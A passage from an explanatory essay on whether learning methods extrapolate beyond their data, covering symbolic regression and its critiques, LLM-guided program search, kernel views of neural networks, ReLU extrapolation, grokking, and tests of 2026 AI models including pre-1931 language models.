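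Building blocks mattered as much. With cosine available, the search found the single pendulum's exact law, ω² − 19.6·cos θ, where θ is the angle and ω the speed of rotation. With sine but no cosine, it used a sine shifted by a quarter turn, which is equivalent and holds at every angle. With neither, it found ω² + 9.7108·θ² − 0.7042·θ⁴. We can compare how much energy of position the two laws assign to a raised pendulum:

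| Angle from hanging straight down | Exact law | Formula without sine or cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 40° | 4.59 | 4.57 |
| 90° | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| 180° (upright) | 39.2 | 27.2 |
| 360° (one full turn) | 0 | −714 |

A user who saw only swings up to 90 degrees would have little reason to suspect the polynomial.

The method later became a program called Eureqa. According to Science News' *Software Scientist*, Eureqa reproduced the seven known equations for how yeast processes glucose, mostly in the same form and with different constants.

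### How much physics did the search receive?

Schmidt and Lipson chose which quantities to measure, converted camera positions into angles, and included sine and cosine among the building blocks, although they wrote that their algorithm worked without any prior knowledge of physics or geometry. They acknowledged that the choice of variables affects the result. From positions alone, the search found the circle on which the pendulum moves. With velocities it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found Newton's second law.

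The mathematician Christopher Hillar and the neuroscientist Friedrich Sommer found a deeper problem in the fitness measure. In *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2012), which the journal Science had declined to publish, they proved that the printed measure for systems with more than two variables can't distinguish between formulas. Let r be the measured change in x per unit of y, and let fₓ and f_y be the rates at which a candidate formula changes with x and with y. The measure compares r with the ratio

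(f_y + r·fₓ) / (fₓ + f_y/r)

The top of this fraction is r times the bottom, so the fraction equals r for every formula. Hillar and Sommer confirmed this on Schmidt and Lipson's recordings of a weight on springs, where all the candidates they tried scored the same. Schmidt and Lipson had mentioned varying the signs in the measure, but all formulas would still get equal scores.

Hillar and Sommer concluded that the experiments had probably used a different measure, which does find the energy law in the same recordings. They argued that this measure has physics built into it, so the claim of no prior knowledge was false. With one choice of sign, the measure follows from Hamilton's equations, which describe motion in terms of energy. With the other, it amounts to Newton's second law for certain forces.

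For a single pendulum, the version based on Hamilton's equations only requires the formula to stay constant over time, which is the definition of a conserved quantity and can be written down without any physics. The criticism is stronger for a double pendulum, because energy passes between the arms, and a measure that checks the position and velocity of one arm at a time assumes more about how they interact. Hillar and Sommer circulated an earlier version of their critique, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, in 2009, and a bibliography of genetic programming lists a rebuttal from that year under Schmidt's name.

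The recovered laws are equally accurate outside the recordings, whoever deserves the credit for them. But the dispute over credit affects what we can expect when nobody knows which quantities to measure or what kind of law to look for. Ball (2009) raised a further doubt, which applies to human physicists too. Some of their basic concepts, such as force, may be convenient guesses that work well, and it is often unsettled whether they correspond to anything real.

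### A wrong formula that extrapolates

In *Equation search, part 2*, the statistician Andrew Gelman tested Eureqa on 40 points he had generated, without measurement errors, from the formula for the long side of a right-angled triangle, y = √(x₁² + x₂²), with x₁ between 0 and 10 and x₂ between 0 and 20. Eureqa soon produced formulas that fitted almost perfectly, but the true one was not among them. When he let it use powers, it found the true formula in about 25 minutes.

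The wrong formulas also did well on new data. One with 51 nodes had an average error of 0.001 on the training points and 0.003 on new ones. But Gelman drew the new points from the same range as the training points, and readers of his blog replied that performance outside that range was what mattered. One expected a wider range to reveal overfitting.

We can check this with one of the formulas he listed, which has 17 nodes:

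y = x₂ + x₁²/(1.94·x₂ + x₁²/(x₁ + x₂))

At x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 10 the formula gives 100.65, and the true answer is 100.50. It stays within 1 per cent of the truth for all positive inputs, however large. Doubling both inputs doubles its output, as it does for a real triangle, so the formula is as accurate for large triangles as for small ones of the same shape. The reader's prediction is therefore wrong here, at least for positive numbers. But the formula fails if x₁ is a coordinate that can be negative. At x₁ = −20 and x₂ = 10 it gives −9.4, while the true distance is 22.4.

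A genetic programming search can miss the true formula and still extrapolate if it captures the right property of the process. Gelman doubted that the method would help much in his own field, social science, because it has no conservation laws to discover.

### Tests on real data

For most of the field's history, researchers tested symbolic regression only on cases from the same source as the training data. Orzechowski, La Cava and Moore (2018), in *Where are we now?*, compared four genetic programming methods with ten other learners on 94 real data sets, each time training on a random 75 per cent of the cases and testing on the rest. A genetic programming method had the best average rank on the test data when it could evaluate a million formulas. Its lead over a small neural network and two methods based on decision trees was not statistically significant, and genetic programming was generally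 10 to 1,000 times slower. One of the four methods, whose formulas grew exponentially in size, dropped the most places between the training and test rankings. Because the splits were random, the study does not show how the formulas behave outside the training range.

Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, tested whether synthetic examples improve predictions where real examples are sparse. They estimated how densely the examples lay in each of six data sets and treated the sparsest 10 per cent as extrapolation. A "teacher" model, trained on the real data, predicted outputs for synthetic inputs near those sparse points. They then trained a "student" model with and without the synthetic examples and compared its errors.

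In the table below, the widely used program PySR found the student, a formula that balances accuracy against size. The figures show how much its error changed in the sparse regions, so a negative number is an improvement. Random forests, one of the teachers, average the predictions of many decision trees.

| Data set | Neural network as teacher | Random forest as teacher | Most accurate formula as teacher |
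|---|---|---|---|
| AF1 | −39% | +19% | −12% |
| AF2 | −50% | −23% | −15% |
| Pollen | −44% | −25% | −14% |
| Red wine | +31% | −17% | −1% |
| White wine | +17% | −16% | −2% |

On the sixth data set, Gurson, nearly all the teachers helped. The most accurate formula was the only teacher that helped this student on every data set, though it helped very little on the wine data. Other combinations did much worse, and one more than doubled the student's error on the pollen data. The invented examples reduced errors in the sparse regions for 52 of the 96 combinations, including those with neural networks and random forests as students, and 43 of these reductions were significant.

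The invented examples contain no new measurements, so they can't correct any errors the teacher makes in the sparse regions. They can only keep the student's formula from making extreme predictions there. A random forest suits this purpose, even though its predictions outside the training range are constant. Ramlan and Kronberger suggest training several versions and keeping the one that does best on held-back data from the dense regions, because versions that did well there almost always did well in the sparse regions too. Relying on this pattern seems reasonable near the edge of the data, but it would be a much bigger assumption at speed 10, which is more than twice as fast as any of our readings.

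### Limits on a formula's shape

We often know something about a law before we know its formula. For instance, stopping distance can't be negative and should rise with speed. In *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021) built such knowledge into the search by limiting a formula's values and slopes.

Researchers have used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, to check a formula over a whole range of inputs. If x lies between 0 and 20, the slope of x·x, which is x + x, lies between 0 and 40, so x·x never falls over that range. The calculated range can be wider than the true one. For example, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives it a range from −20 to 20 because it treats the two x's as if they could differ. A search may therefore reject a good formula.

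On the braking data, these limits would rule out the formula with a division and the one that predicts a negative distance at speed 20. They would not rule out x·x + x¹²/10⁹, which is always positive and rising but predicts 1,100 at speed 10. We would need an upper limit on the distance or slope to exclude it.

Kronberger and colleagues tested two algorithms with such limits on a formula's shape, using 19 synthetic and four real problems. Both found formulas that respected the limits, while ordinary symbolic regression did not. Polynomials with the same kind of limits had the lowest test errors but were much longer. The knowledge about shape therefore seems to have helped more than the genetic search.

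### Benchmarks outside the training range

Several recent benchmarks test extrapolation directly. *Exhaustive Canonical Skeletons Generation* (2026) trains each method on the middle 90 per cent of the data and tests it on the lowest and highest 5 per cent. It also criticises a popular collection of equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, because some variables have such narrow ranges that a method can't identify the equation's form from the data. If all our braking readings lay between speeds 3 and 3.1, for example, the straight line 6.1x − 9.3 would match the law to within 0.003, but it would give 51.7 at speed 10 instead of 100.

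*Complex Equation Learner* (2026) introduces a method for formulas that contain division and tests it on inputs strictly outside the training range. *SymbolicArena* (2026) compares 15 algorithms on 50 tasks selected from 664. It also adds errors of 1 and 5 per cent to the training outputs, which can hide the difference between the true formula and a rival.

*ERBench* (2026) instead scores an algorithm by whether it recovers a known formula from the training data, because there may be too little test data from outside the training range to separate good models from bad ones. An algorithm that passes has found a formula that holds everywhere the true one does. But an algorithm can fail this test and still find a formula that extrapolates well, as the triangle formula does for positive inputs.

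### When a language model proposes the changes

Most random changes to a long formula or program make it worse. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose changes and an automatic checker to select which ones to keep.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced that year, gives a language model some of the best programs so far and prompts it to write a better one. A separate program runs and scores each proposal. One task was to pack items of different sizes, arriving one at a time, into as few bins as possible. The search used sets of 120 items, and the resulting rule extrapolated to sets of 1,000. On those larger sets, it used about 2.5 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the common rule of putting each item into the fullest bin with room for it used 4.9 per cent more.

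AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from the same company, can revise much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. The checker can confirm algebraically that the new method works for all such tables, so no extrapolation is necessary. For bin packing, the checker measures performance only on the sets it runs, so performance on larger sets needs further tests.

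In searches for scientific equations, a language model typically writes the form of an equation and an ordinary fitting program finds the constants. *L2G-SR* (2026), which trains a guide for such searches, tested its formulas on 10,000 inputs outside the training distribution without adjusting them. On one problem about an oscillating system, 91 per cent of the predictions were within 1 per cent of the truth, but this figure excludes the 500 predictions with the largest relative errors. Those may be the ones a user needs to know about, because a formula's error can grow without limit on a small share of inputs, as it does for x·x + 0.1/(10 − x) near x = 10.

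*L2G-SR* also reports some large failures on a separate collection of invented problems. On the physics problems, one of the older methods had a squared error outside the training distribution 6,550 times as large as the variation in the data. Always predicting the average would have given a ratio of about 1. On the materials problems, the same method's ratio was only 0.0007.

Comparing equations only with the training data can't distinguish x·x from another formula that fits equally well. A language model is far more likely to propose x·x for braking, because textbooks contain that law. This inductive bias comes from what people have already written and may be very good for extrapolation, but it also makes it hard to know whether the system derived a law from the data or reproduced it from text.

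In 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues published LLM-SRBench, a benchmark designed to separate the two. One part rearranges known equations into unfamiliar forms, and the best system at the time recovered 31.5 per cent of them. *SymbolicLM* (2026) reports strong results on this part for a language model trained specifically for symbolic regression. Rearranging makes an equation harder to recite, but a model that has memorised y = x² needs only one step of algebra to get x = √y. Another part adds invented terms to known equations, so a model can recall only part of the answer.

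A system that has memorized the braking law will still predict correctly at speed 10, but that isn't evidence that it could find a law nobody has written down. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method is better evidence of that, because there was no published method of the same kind for it to memorize.

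## Do neural networks and language models go beyond their examples?

A neural network needs only four units to match the five braking readings. Each unit multiplies its input by a number called a weight, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call such a unit a ReLU (rectified linear unit). The network then weights the outputs and adds them up, which can give

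y = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2) + 2·max(0, x − 3)

This is correct at speeds 0 to 4 and gives 58 at speed 10. Larger networks have many layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The weights start at random values. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates how the error on the training set would change if each weight were slightly larger, moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

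### Is a trained network a kernel machine?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that if the steps of gradient descent are small enough, a neural network's prediction is approximately a weighted sum of kernel similarities to the training examples. He argued that a neural network is therefore more like a support vector machine, which compares a new case with stored examples, than it looks, even though the network stores only its weights.

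The proof tracks how each training example changes a prediction. Take the model y = w·x, where x is speed and w starts at zero, trained with a step size of 0.001 to reduce half the squared error. At speed 4, the model predicts 0 instead of 16. In the first step, this example raises w by 0.001 × 16 × 4 = 0.064, which raises the prediction at speed 10 by 0.64. That increase is the product of the step size, the error of 16, and 4 × 10 = 40. The factor of 40 measures how strongly training on speed 4 affects the prediction at speed 10.

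A network with many weights works in the same way. Let ∇f(x) be the list of numbers that give the effect of each weight on the prediction at x, and let eᵢ be the amount by which the prediction for training example i is too low. One step of size ε changes the prediction for a new input x by about

ε·Σ eᵢ·(∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ))

The product in brackets is the tangent kernel. It is large if the weights that affect the prediction at x also affect the prediction at xᵢ in the same direction. Adding up all the steps gives

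final prediction = initial prediction + Σ aᵢ·K(x, xᵢ)

where K is the tangent kernel accumulated over the whole of training, and aᵢ is the average error on example i during training, weighted by the tangent kernel.

Domingos concludes that networks, like other kernel machines, memorise their examples and match new cases against them. He describes the weights as the training examples superimposed, and doubts the common view that networks discover new ways of representing data. He thinks the theorem helps explain why a network's performance can drop quickly on cases further from the nearest training example.

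One objection, which Domingos acknowledges in a remark, is that the weights aᵢ depend on the new input x, whereas a support vector machine's weights stay the same after training. If weights may vary with x, we could write any function as a₁(x)·K(x, x₁), using a single training example, by setting a₁(x) to the function's value divided by the kernel. Domingos's weights aren't arbitrary, because they come from training, but their dependence on x makes the resemblance to a support vector machine weaker than his title suggests. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the weights hard to interpret for the same reason. They point out that the exact kernel machine is the network's rate of change at each moment of training, not the finished network.

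Another objection is that training shapes the kernel. Unlike the usual kernel of a support vector machine, K depends on the path the weights took during training, and therefore on the data. Domingos replies that gradient descent only selects from features that the network's structure already provides. But he also says that inputs far apart can be close as measured by K, such as the peaks of a sine wave. Such a kernel isn't local, so his explanation of why networks fail far from their data doesn't apply to it.

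The theorem also covers models that extrapolate perfectly. If the model is y = w·x², gradient descent on the braking data leads to w = 1 and a prediction of 100 at speed 10. The tangent kernel, x²·xᵢ², stays fixed during training, so this model is an ordinary kernel machine. Whether a kernel machine extrapolates depends on its kernel, as it did for support vector machines.

The theorem assumes infinitely small steps, so it may not describe real training accurately. Courtois and his co-authors extended it to steps of ordinary size, with an error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. One of their experiments used 10,000 steps of size 0.01, which makes that sum 1, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee a close match. Domingos left open whether a similar result holds for every variant of gradient descent used in practice.

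### Learning an algorithm or only its usual results

Courtois and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent can find a correct general method when the network can represent one. They began with 1,024 points in a plane, some on a circle of radius 1 and others within 0.5 of its centre. A network with 151 adjustable numbers learned to separate the two groups without error, with the boundary at a radius of about 0.75, halfway between them.

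In a harder task, the network received strings of 64 digits with exactly two ones and had to decide whether the middle position lay between them. Copying the nearest example doesn't work, because strings that are equally close to a new string can have different answers. Courtois and his co-authors trained a network on 1,024 strings, and it made no mistakes when tested on all 2,016 possible strings. According to the tangent kernel, the most similar strings were those with exactly one of their two ones in the same place.

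They then trained a much larger network to fill in the outlines of irregular shapes. A short algorithm can do this by moving along each row of pixels, counting how many times it has crossed the outline, and filling in pixels while the count is odd. The network trained on 10,000 images, and its filled shapes overlapped the correct ones by 99.80 per cent. It also filled in some confusing new shapes perfectly. But on a still more complicated shape the overlap fell to 51 per cent, which wouldn't have happened if the network had learned to count crossings.

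To investigate the failure, Courtois and colleagues reduced the problem to a single row of 128 digits and designed a network whose structure matched the counting algorithm. They trained it on 10,000 of the more than 200 trillion possible rows with ten ones. Two channels in each layer are enough to carry out the algorithm, but with fewer than eight, the network learned it only when its weights started very close to the right values. With eight or more, it always learned the algorithm, and its error was only about 0.0000001 on rows with 20 ones, twice as many as in any training example.

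The network stopped finding the algorithm when Courtois and his co-authors made a small change to its structure, enlarging one of the filters. When they added layers, it reached a nearly correct solution, but its error rose from about 0.001 on rows with ten ones to 0.01 on rows with 20. They took this as support for Domingos, concluding that networks learn only by similarity and that nothing guarantees correct extrapolation. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first isn't, because gradient descent produced both the network that learned the algorithm and the networks that didn't. If Domingos's theorem describes them all, it can't explain why some failed.

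### Straight lines, constants and waves

Outside the training range, the type of unit largely determines how a network continues a curve. A ReLU network's surface is made of flat pieces, and far enough from the data there are no more edges between them, so the predictions lie on a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens almost immediately. When they trained networks on curved functions, straight lines fitted to the predictions just outside the training range always explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also proved that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, the remaining curvature shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin.

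The four-unit network above continues past the last braking reading in a straight line with a slope of 7. If training found the true slope of x² at speed 4, which is 8, the prediction at speed 10 would rise from 58 to 64, still short of the true value of 100. A slope of 14 would give exactly 100, but it would predict 30 at speed 5, where the true value is 25, and 240 at speed 20, where the true value is 400. No straight line can follow x², and more readings between 0 and 4 wouldn't help. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks likewise failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

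Neural networks can continue a function that is a straight line or plane, but only if the training inputs lie in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when some of the training inputs were always positive or one of them never varied. Freeborn describes an experiment by Gary Marcus in which one input never varied. Marcus trained a network on even numbers to return whatever number it received. The network did this for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so the training data contained no information about what to do with a 1 in the last digit.

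Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that ReLU networks of any fixed size eventually continue in a straight line, and that networks of tanh units, whose output levels off, eventually become constant, so neither can continue a repeating pattern such as the seasons. They also trained networks with 512 units on a sine wave between −5 and 5, leaving out the part between −1 and 1. The networks matched the training points but missed the wave in the gap and outside the range.

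A unit called Snake computes x + sin²(x), which combines a straight line with a wave. A Snake network continued a sine wave at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong height.

| Unit | Output for large inputs | How a network with one hidden layer continues |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | grows steadily | straight line |
| tanh | levels off | constant |
| Snake | grows with ripples | can continue a wave |
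| x² | grows as the square | can continue a quadratic curve |

Xu and colleagues found the result for the last unit. It no longer held when they added layers, because squaring a square produces higher powers.

On ordinary image classification, Snake did about as well as ReLU. Similarly, Wilson and Adams found kernels that agreed near the training data but gave very different forecasts. The theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function covers only a bounded region, so it doesn't support the argument, sometimes made, that networks must be able to extrapolate. Ziyin and colleagues proved that a wide enough Snake network can match any reasonably smooth periodic function everywhere, but their proof shows only that the right weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them.

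Building the right kind of curve into the network can also help with complicated problems. Xu and her co-authors studied graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points, on tasks such as finding the shortest route through a network of roads. The shortest distance to a town can be found by adding the shortest distance to each neighbouring town to the length of the road from there, then taking the smallest sum. If the network takes the minimum automatically, its units only have to learn addition, which is linear. With suitable structure and training data, such networks made good predictions on graphs of sizes not included in training. Somebody had to know which operation to supply, as with a kernel or a set of building blocks for genetic programming.

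### Drift towards the average answer

A straight line's errors can grow without limit, but networks that classify images often make more cautious predictions. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images or texts became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the best answer possible without using the input. For a model trained to minimise squared error, this is the average of the training outputs, which is 6 for the five braking readings. A classifier's predicted probabilities move towards the proportions of the labels in the training set.

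They tested this on eight data sets, including photographs with added noise, sketches of objects that the networks had learned from photographs, and product reviews. To measure how much the new data differed from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The more easily it could do this, the closer the networks' predictions came to the constant answer. This pattern did not hold for images deliberately altered to mislead a network.

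Kang and her co-authors traced the effect through the layers. The weights respond strongly to the few combinations of features that matter in the training data. An unfamiliar image contains less of these combinations, so its signal becomes weaker from layer to layer. The final output then comes mostly from the constants that the units add, which happen to produce something close to the best constant answer.

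This finding is compatible with the one about straight lines because the two concern different kinds of new input. A speed of 10 is higher than the speeds in the training data, so it produces a stronger signal in a ReLU network. A rotated digit has about the same total brightness as an upright one but a different pattern, so it produces a weaker signal. The network doesn't follow the law behind the data in either case.

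The drift can still be useful if the constant answer is safe. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for choosing the right label, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, choosing one blindly would earn −3.5 on average, so the best constant answer is to abstain. The networks therefore abstained more often on unfamiliar images, although nobody had trained them to recognise such images.

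### A network that completes the table

Large networks can memorise. Freeborn cites a 2017 study in which they learned completely random labels with no training errors. The same networks generalised well when the labels were real, so being able to memorise doesn't prevent a network from finding a pattern. In one well-studied case, researchers have watched a network memorise its examples first and find the pattern later.

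In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 plus 5 is 2. The networks learned from part of the table for an operation and were tested on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so the inputs did not show the order of the numbers. In one experiment, a network trained on half the table for division with 97 numbers. It was nearly perfect on that half in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed little sign of improvement until step 100,000, but was nearly perfect by about step 1,000,000. The researchers called this delayed success "grokking".

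Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network does this for addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. They trained it on 30 per cent of the addition table, about 3,800 of 12,769 pairs, and it learned to complete the rest almost without error. Its weights carry out the sum as a rotation. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2.

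The network uses five such dials at once. On these, adding 1 turns the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 parts in 113 of a full circle. For each possible answer c, the network computes

cos(w(a + b − c))

on every dial, where w is the angle for one step, and adds up the results. If c is the right answer, every cosine is 1, so with equal weights the total is 5. For an answer that is one too high, the total is about −2. A single dial with steps of 1/113 of a circle would separate the two much less clearly, with 1 for the right answer and 0.998 for its neighbour.

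Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's calculations. Its accuracy fell to chance without the five rotation speeds, but its performance improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent of possible speeds. They also found that the rotations develop gradually while the test results are still poor, and that the sudden improvement comes later, when training removes the memorised answers.

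That removal depends on weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Memorising thousands of separate answers apparently needs larger weights than rotating a few dials. Weight decay is therefore an inductive bias, and in the experiments by Power and colleagues it more than halved the number of examples needed. But for the operation x³ + xy² + y with 97 numbers, the networks only memorised, even when they had 95 per cent of the table.

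Later work, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), shows that a network uses a related method for multiplication, turning it into addition by treating each number as a power of some fixed number. When working with remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 can be treated as 3² and 6 as 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which leaves 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. Earlier researchers had looked for the rotations with the numbers in their ordinary order, where the calculation seems to involve every possible speed. However, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), different training settings can lead networks to different mechanisms for adding.

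In grokking, the network generalises to new pairs of numbers that each appear in the training data, so it does not extrapolate beyond a range of numbers. A 114th symbol would have no position on the dials. But the network does more than copy its nearest neighbours or fit a curve. Copying a neighbour's answer would always be wrong, because any training pair that shares one number with the new pair has a different sum. The rotations correctly describe clock arithmetic, and they give the right answer for pairs that the network has never received.

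### Language models and reasoning in steps

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions. It often does better on hard questions if it first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. These steps may carry out a general method or only imitate solutions in the training data.

It is difficult to tell whether a commercial model is going beyond its examples, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what it trained on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoided this problem by training language models from scratch on artificial tasks, then changing the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the question. For braking problems, comparable changes would be to ask for the speed instead of the distance, to chain four calculations where the training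 examples had three, or to reword the question. The study called the models' reasoning a mirage because it worked on problems like the training examples but was brittle beyond them.

This is good evidence that training a model to write out steps doesn't by itself give it a general method. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, which have trained on many more tasks, lengths and formats, so a change that is new to a small model may be familiar to them. They may also have learned methods that the small models didn't need for their narrow training set. In the experiments by Power and her co-authors, whether a network memorised or generalised depended on the operation, the share of the table used for training and the length of training.

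### What the proofs and puzzles of 2026 add

In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). One is an algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best quantities when all the limits on them are linear. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes grows only moderately with the size of the problem and doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

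In December, Google DeepMind followed with a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. According to Radar Digital (*DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...*, December 2026), a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

None of these solutions could have been in the training data, since nobody had found them. However, as with AlphaEvolve's multiplication method, we don't have to trust an extrapolation once the proof has been checked. A system can also fail many times, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one valid proof.

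Search and checking can't account for everything, though. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, and at each step one of 100 possible moves is right. A random attempt would have one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of finding the proof. To succeed once in 1,000 attempts, a model has to choose the right move about 87 per cent of the time. Doing that on a problem nobody has solved is a very demanding form of generalisation. The proof may still combine familiar moves in a new arrangement, which is how Yudkowsky thought causal models could predict something new.

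The same figures help reconcile the proofs with the mirage study. A model that is right 87 per cent of the time at each step will almost always fail a 50-step problem if it gets only one attempt, but will probably solve it given a checker and enough attempts. Most questions have no checker, however, including how far a car will travel on an untested road.

The puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 are closer to that situation. They are small interactive environments without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced them in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all of the environments, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November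 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up, Mowshowitz reported the same month in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

A proof checker can't account for these scores. A player can search by trial and error, but it has to infer the rules from the results, which is a form of induction. The scores don't measure how different the environments were from the models' training data. Once a test is public, developers can train models on similar games, which makes new environments more familiar to them. Even so, a model that works out the rules of a new game is doing more than recalling the most similar old one. These results count strongly against the view that language models fail whenever a task is new.

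### Could a model from 1930 invent the transistor?

In 2021, a participant in an online debate argued that neural networks can't extrapolate, and that more data only widens the region in which they interpolate. He proposed a test that a model could not pass by remembering the answer. He predicted that no future GPT model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier, even if given the correct values of the physical constants, would ever produce the design of a transistor, which physicists at Bell Labs built in 1947. Since the basic equation of quantum mechanics dates from 1926, he thought that getting from the text to the invention required only logic and mathematics, and that GPT models would never be capable of that reasoning.

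This test requires a model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a current model to forget everything after 1930 doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later events, particularly when those events bear on the question only indirectly.

Several groups have now trained such models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion weights, trained on English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They propose testing such models on inventions that came after their training text, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. But they don't report that talkie has rediscovered any of them.

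Levine and his co-authors tested whether models trained on text from before digital computers can learn to program. They showed the models a few short Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the modern web, but larger ones did slightly better. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the program that decodes it, which required changing one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and his co-authors think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It could also be a lucky edit, since a model can try many small changes in 100 attempts.

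Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. Old books often come with modern introductions or the wrong date, and talkie could describe some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their text more strictly and trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on books and documents from 1700 to 1913. They then measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913 than to earlier ones, while for a modern model the date made little difference. This suggests the filtering mostly worked.

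The idea for a transistor may also be in a model's training text. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, recounts that William Shockley wanted Bell Labs to base its first transistor patent on his idea of controlling a current in a solid with an electric field. The company's lawyers refused because they had found earlier patents by Julius Lilienfeld for the same idea. One of those dates from 1930, so it may well be in the training text of a model like talkie, and if the model described a field-effect transistor, it might be repeating Lilienfeld. A fairer test would remove his patents, or ask for the point-contact transistor that John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built. Their device controlled the current with "holes", places where an electron is missing, instead of an electric field, and that idea was new.

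The wording of the question also matters, because asking for an amplifier made from a small piece of germanium with three contacts would reveal much of the invention.

If today's historical models failed to invent a transistor, it would mean little, because they struggle with school science. On a set of easy questions, talkie answered 55.8 per cent correctly and the model from 1913 answered 43.3 per cent, according to Luo and colleagues. A modern model with only 4 billion weights answered 77.4 per cent correctly.

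The forecast therefore remains untested, but the argument for it has become much weaker. Its author thought that GPT models would never manage the necessary logic and mathematics, and their successors have since solved open problems in optimisation and number theory. But those successors trained on vast amounts of modern text, and there is far less text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion word fragments of it, which they expect to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model was far from able to solve such problems.

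## Which methods do best outside the range of their training data?

Researchers usually compare learners on a random split of one pool of examples. Nearly every test case then closely resembles some of the training examples, so the result only measures how well a model predicts new cases from the same source. In chemistry, for example, a data set may list one compound at many temperatures. After a random split, a model can score well just by interpolating between the temperatures it trained on. *Data-Driven Materials Discovery and Synthesis using Machine Learning Methods* (2022) warns that such scores are far too optimistic for anyone trying to discover new materials.

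A test of extrapolation has to hold back a whole region of the data, such as a cluster of similar cases, all the highest values, or everything recorded after a certain date. Suppose we have nine braking runs on a dry road, at speeds 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2. A year later, worn brakes lengthen every stop by 20 per cent. The table shows the average errors of a nearest-neighbour method and a fitted formula.

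| Runs held back | Nearest neighbour | y = a·x² |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random (1.2, 4.0 and 9.2) | 1.0 | 0 |
| The middle cluster (4.0 to 4.2) | 15.4 | 0 |
| The fastest cluster (9.0 to 9.2) | 65.2 | 0 |
| The same nine speeds a year later | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Both methods appear to do very well on the random split. The middle cluster lies within the range of training speeds, but the nearest neighbour's error is 15 times as large there as on the random split, because the closest remaining run is at speed 1.2. The formula loses its advantage only in the last test, where the law has changed.

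### Why trees stop at the highest value
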